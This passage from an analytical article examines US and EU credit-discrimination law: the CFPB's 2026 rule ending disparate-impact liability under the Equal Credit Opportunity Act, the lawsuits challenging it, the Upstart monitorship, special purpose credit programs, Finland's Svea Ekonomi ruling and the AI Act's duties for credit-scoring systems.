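| Alternative A | 0.719 | 60% | 48% | 0.80 |
| Alternative B | 0.700 | 58% | 52% | 0.90 |

Under the old test, a lender would have struggled to defend the existing model against alternative A. Alternative B is a harder case because it predicts noticeably worse, and Regulation B never specified how much accuracy a lender had to give up.

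### Upstart and the price of a smaller gap

Upstart, an online lending platform, faced this question after critics objected to its use of applicants' education. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, compared the offers Upstart made to invented applicants who differed only in where they had studied. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black university, would have paid nearly $3,500 more on a five-year, $30,000 loan than a graduate of New York University.

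Later that year Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund agreed to let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax monitor the platform's lending. The monitor found that Black applicants were significantly less likely than white applicants to be approved, and it looked for less discriminatory models. In its final report, in March 2024, the monitor said it had reached an impasse with Upstart over whether a model that narrowed the gap but predicted slightly less well was a real alternative.

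The monitor wanted to treat two models as equally good if the difference between them was within the margin of statistical uncertainty. Upstart objected that even small losses of accuracy could matter to its business. The wording of the old commentary partly supported both sides, since "as well" suggests that a lender does not have to accept any loss, while "reasonably" suggests that it should tolerate a trivial one.

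The monitor's proposal would stop a lender from defending a large disparity with a difference in accuracy that may be due to chance. But the margin depends on how much test data the lender has. Suppose the existing model has an AUC of 0.720, give or take 0.005. An alternative at 0.717 is within the margin. With four times as much data, the margin would shrink to about 0.0025, and the same alternative would fall outside it. A small lender would therefore have to accept larger losses of accuracy than a big one, for reasons unrelated to its business needs.

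A limit on lost profit would be closer to the question in the commentary. The lender could estimate its profit with each model and accept the alternative if the loss were below, say, 0.5%. To set that limit, somebody would still have to judge how much profit a lender should give up to reduce a disparity.

### The CFPB's case against disparate impact

The CFPB published its final rule on 22 April 2026 (91 Fed. Reg. 21,620), and it took effect on 21 July. Regulation B now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for the effects test. A lender that uses neutral criteria violates the Act only if the criteria work as proxies for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied them intending to help or harm people on that basis. The rule also narrows a ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. The CFPB adopted the changes as proposed, although most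 of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed them.

The CFPB's main argument is based on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race, sex and other protected characteristics. The Supreme Court has held that some other civil rights laws cover disparate impact, largely because they refer to the consequences of an action. For instance, the Fair Housing Act forbids anyone to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The CFPB finds no such language in the credit statute.

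Another section of the Fair Housing Act covers mortgages and other property transactions, and it is a more awkward precedent for the CFPB. It forbids companies to discriminate because of race, in words much like those of the credit statute, and does not mention effects. Yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it covers disparate impact too.

The CFPB replies that this section sits beside an exemption for property appraisers who consider factors other than race. Such an exemption would be pointless if using neutral factors could never break the law, so it suggests that Congress had disparate impact in mind. The two laws do differ here, because the exemptions in the credit statute, such as the one for age, excuse only the open use of a protected characteristic. However, the CFPB concedes in a footnote that Congress added the appraisers' exemption well after it wrote the section.

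The old regulation relied on congressional reports from the 1970s, which endorsed *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact. The CFPB accepts that these reports favour its opponents but gives them little weight against the Act's text. Two federal appeals courts had found that the Act covers disparate impact and two had assumed so, but the CFPB discounts these decisions because it considers their reasoning thin. The Supreme Court has never decided the question.

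The CFPB also argues that disparate-impact liability undermines the Act's purpose, because a lender that fears a lawsuit over unequal results has a reason to consider race when designing its policies and may avoid new methods that would widen access to credit.

### The two lawsuits

The first suit, filed in Washington, DC, on 27 May 2026, asks the court to strike down the rule. National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that "on the basis of" refers to effects because the Supreme Court used the phrase that way in *Griggs*. The CFPB answers that the Court in *Griggs* used "on the basis of" and "because of" interchangeably, which makes it doubtful that the phrase has a special meaning. The complaint makes a stronger point in noting that Congress cited *Griggs* as a guide when it expanded the Act. It adds that bills to limit the Act to intentional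 discrimination failed in 1995 and 1997, but this is weaker evidence because bills fail for many reasons.

The plaintiffs also challenge how the CFPB made the rule. They say the agency allowed only 32 days for comments over the Thanksgiving holiday, skipped a required review of the effects on small businesses, and supported its claims about costs with general economic theory instead of evidence. They also argue that Russell Vought, the acting director, had no lawful authority to issue the rule. Two plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, help lenders test their models for discrimination, and the plaintiffs allege that both have lost work as lenders respond to the change.

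The CFPB acknowledges that some people may be more likely to be refused credit or to pay higher prices. It expects this effect to be limited because other laws will still discourage lenders from adopting harmful policies. But if lenders keep testing their models because of those laws, they will save less than the CFPB hopes. Critics raised this point, and the CFPB replied that lenders would still gain something, for example from less demanding examinations.

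The second suit began in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations object to all three parts of the rule: the end of disparate-impact liability, the weaker ban on discouragement, and new limits on credit programmes for particular groups.

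Neither case will settle the matter quickly. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal news site, notes that the plaintiffs in the first case did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule took effect while the case continued. Their request for judgment was due on 29 September, the government's reply on 10 November, and further filings in December.

A judge can still read the Act differently from the rule, because courts no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute. Someone refused a car loan could still bring a disparate-impact claim and ask the court to reject the CFPB's view. But the Act protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later finds the rule invalid, so such a claim would be harder to win for decisions made while the rule was in force.

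### Other laws that still reach disparate impact

The Fair Housing Act still covers disparate impact in mortgages, home equity loans and loans for home repairs. The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate impact regulation, but a repeal would not overturn the Supreme Court's 2015 decision that the Act allows disparate impact claims.

For other loans, the main protection is now state law. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that practices with unequal effects may break state law. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September promising to keep enforcing civil rights law, including in lending.

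In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. The state alleged that Earnest had failed to test its model for disparate impact, and that the model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average default rate at an applicant's college. It also alleged that Earnest had automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. Earnest agreed to set up a system for testing its models and controlling their risks. The settlement does not establish that the allegations were true.

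The federal change most affects inputs like the college default rate. The rate may help to predict repayment, but a lender that uses it judges applicants partly by whether other students at their college repaid their loans. Under the old Regulation B, the lender had to consider whether it could predict repayment as well without the rate. Under the new one, using the rate is lawful unless the lender intentionally uses it as a proxy for a protected trait. The Fair Housing Act doesn't cover student loans, so an applicant in a state without its own disparate-impact rule may have no remedy.

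### Is the search itself discrimination?

Some lenders argue that disparate-impact rules force them to break the ban on disparate treatment. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) describes a suit against the state on these grounds. The CFPB has a similar concern and quotes Justice Antonin Scalia's remark in *Ricci v. DeStefano* that such rules "place a racial thumb on the scales".

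A search for a less discriminatory model produces one that treats applicants with the same record identically, whatever their race, whereas separate thresholds for each race can treat them differently.

This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a blind model can still result from intentional discrimination. If a lender searched for the model that refused the most Black applicants, nobody would excuse the lender just because the finished model ignored race. The new commentary covers the use of proxies to advantage people as well as to disadvantage them. A white applicant who is refused by the new model but would have been approved by the old one could argue that the lender chose the new model because of its racial results.

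The strength of this complaint depends on what the lender did. It might have dropped the college default rate because the input adds almost nothing to accuracy and lowers approvals for Black applicants. That removes an unnecessary obstacle, and the white applicant loses only an advantage that had little to do with repayment. But if the lender gives extra points to graduates of historically Black colleges, whether or not they repay more reliably, it is using the college as a proxy for race, which the new commentary appears to forbid.

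A lender falls between these cases if it keeps adjusting its model until Black applicants' approval rate is 80% of white applicants', and accepts worse predictions to get there. The objection is stronger here because the target determines which model the lender chooses. In the invented search above, a lender could defend alternative A as good modelling, but would have to defend alternative B by arguing that a smaller gap is worth some loss of accuracy. The legal requirement to consider such a trade-off came from the effects test, which the CFPB has now removed.

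Ignoring the racial results doesn't make the choice of model neutral either. When several models are about equally accurate, some applicants will lose whichever one the lender chooses. A search limited to equally accurate models therefore seems easier to justify than the objection suggests. However, the Supreme Court has not decided how its reasoning in *Ricci* applies to credit models, and the CFPB has left lenders uncertain about whether they may keep using estimated race to check their results. Several asked it to confirm that they may, but it declined, saying that the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

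### Credit programmes for particular groups

The Act lets lenders run "special purpose credit programs", which can reserve loans for people who share a protected characteristic. Under the old rules, a bank could design one for Black business owners if it would probably have refused them or offered them worse terms under its usual standards.

The CFPB has now barred for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies. They may still use age, religion, marital status or income from public assistance, but only with evidence that each participant would otherwise be refused credit because of that characteristic. These new limits do not apply to non-profit programmes or those authorised by law. Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines* reports that in June the CFPB also withdrew earlier guidance on how to set up such programmes.

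The CFPB reasons that credit markets have changed since 1976 and that it has no evidence that lenders would refuse participants because of their race or sex. This treats deliberate refusal as the only problem that could justify a special programme. Blattner and Nelson's research on mortgage scores suggests that lenders can also refuse creditworthy minority applicants because their credit files contain too little information, even when no lender intends to exclude them.

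The requirement for evidence about each participant is also almost impossible to meet for some characteristics. Refusing someone credit because of their religion is illegal, so a bank running a programme for a religious group would have to show that each participant would otherwise face illegal discrimination. The requirement is easier to meet for age, because a credit score may lawfully take age into account.

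Programmes based on income or place remain lawful under the Act if they are open to people of every race and sex and the criteria are not a proxy for either. A lender could therefore probably accept a lower credit score in poorer neighbourhoods, as the Philadelphia Fed's researchers proposed, but it could not set a different cut-off for each race.

### Europe: Svea Ekonomi and the AI Act

European law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, much as American law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. EU directives forbid both kinds of discrimination by race or sex in services such as credit. A neutral practice that puts one group at a disadvantage is unlawful unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Protection against discrimination by age or language in lending depends mostly on national law.

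In 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled against the credit company Svea Ekonomi, which had refused credit to a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties who lived in a rural area. He had tried to buy building materials online and had no record of missed payments. The company's score took account of sex, first language, age and place of residence, and gave fewer points to men than to women and to Finnish speakers than to Swedish speakers. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

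The tribunal found that the company had discriminated by relying on statistics about other people without assessing the man's own income and finances. It prohibited the practice and set a conditional fine of €100,000 to enforce the order. That criticism alone would rule out every score, as would the objection to group statistics in Loomis's case. The decision is easier to defend as a ban on generalising from certain characteristics, even when they predict repayment.

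American law would have allowed some of what Svea Ekonomi did. A lender could have used age in a statistically sound score, and place of residence if it was not a deliberate proxy for race or another protected characteristic. Using first language would have been risky because it can stand in for national origin. Using sex would also have been unlawful.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for companies that build and use credit-scoring systems. It classes AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except for systems that detect fraud. Developers must examine their data for bias, document how the system works and allow for human oversight. The Act does not specify a measure of fairness or set a maximum gap between groups. For credit scoring, these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but amendments agreed that year postponed them to 2 December 2027.

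The AI Act also addresses a difficulty American lenders face when they estimate race from surnames. EU data protection law tightly limits the use of especially sensitive data, including ethnic origin, religion and health. The AI Act lets developers process such data to detect and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary and when other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. They must restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The 2026 amendments extended the permission to more systems and to companies that use them, but kept the strict necessity test.

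Lenders can use this permission to test and correct a model, but not to score applicants. The EU's new consumer credit rules, which apply from 20 November 2026, separately forbid lenders to use these especially sensitive kinds of data when assessing whether someone can repay. Sex and age are not among them, so a European lender can usually record both and test its model directly, while an American personal-loan company has to guess an applicant's sex from a first name. Ethnic origin is harder to test for in Europe because even a lender with permission to process the data may have no records of it.
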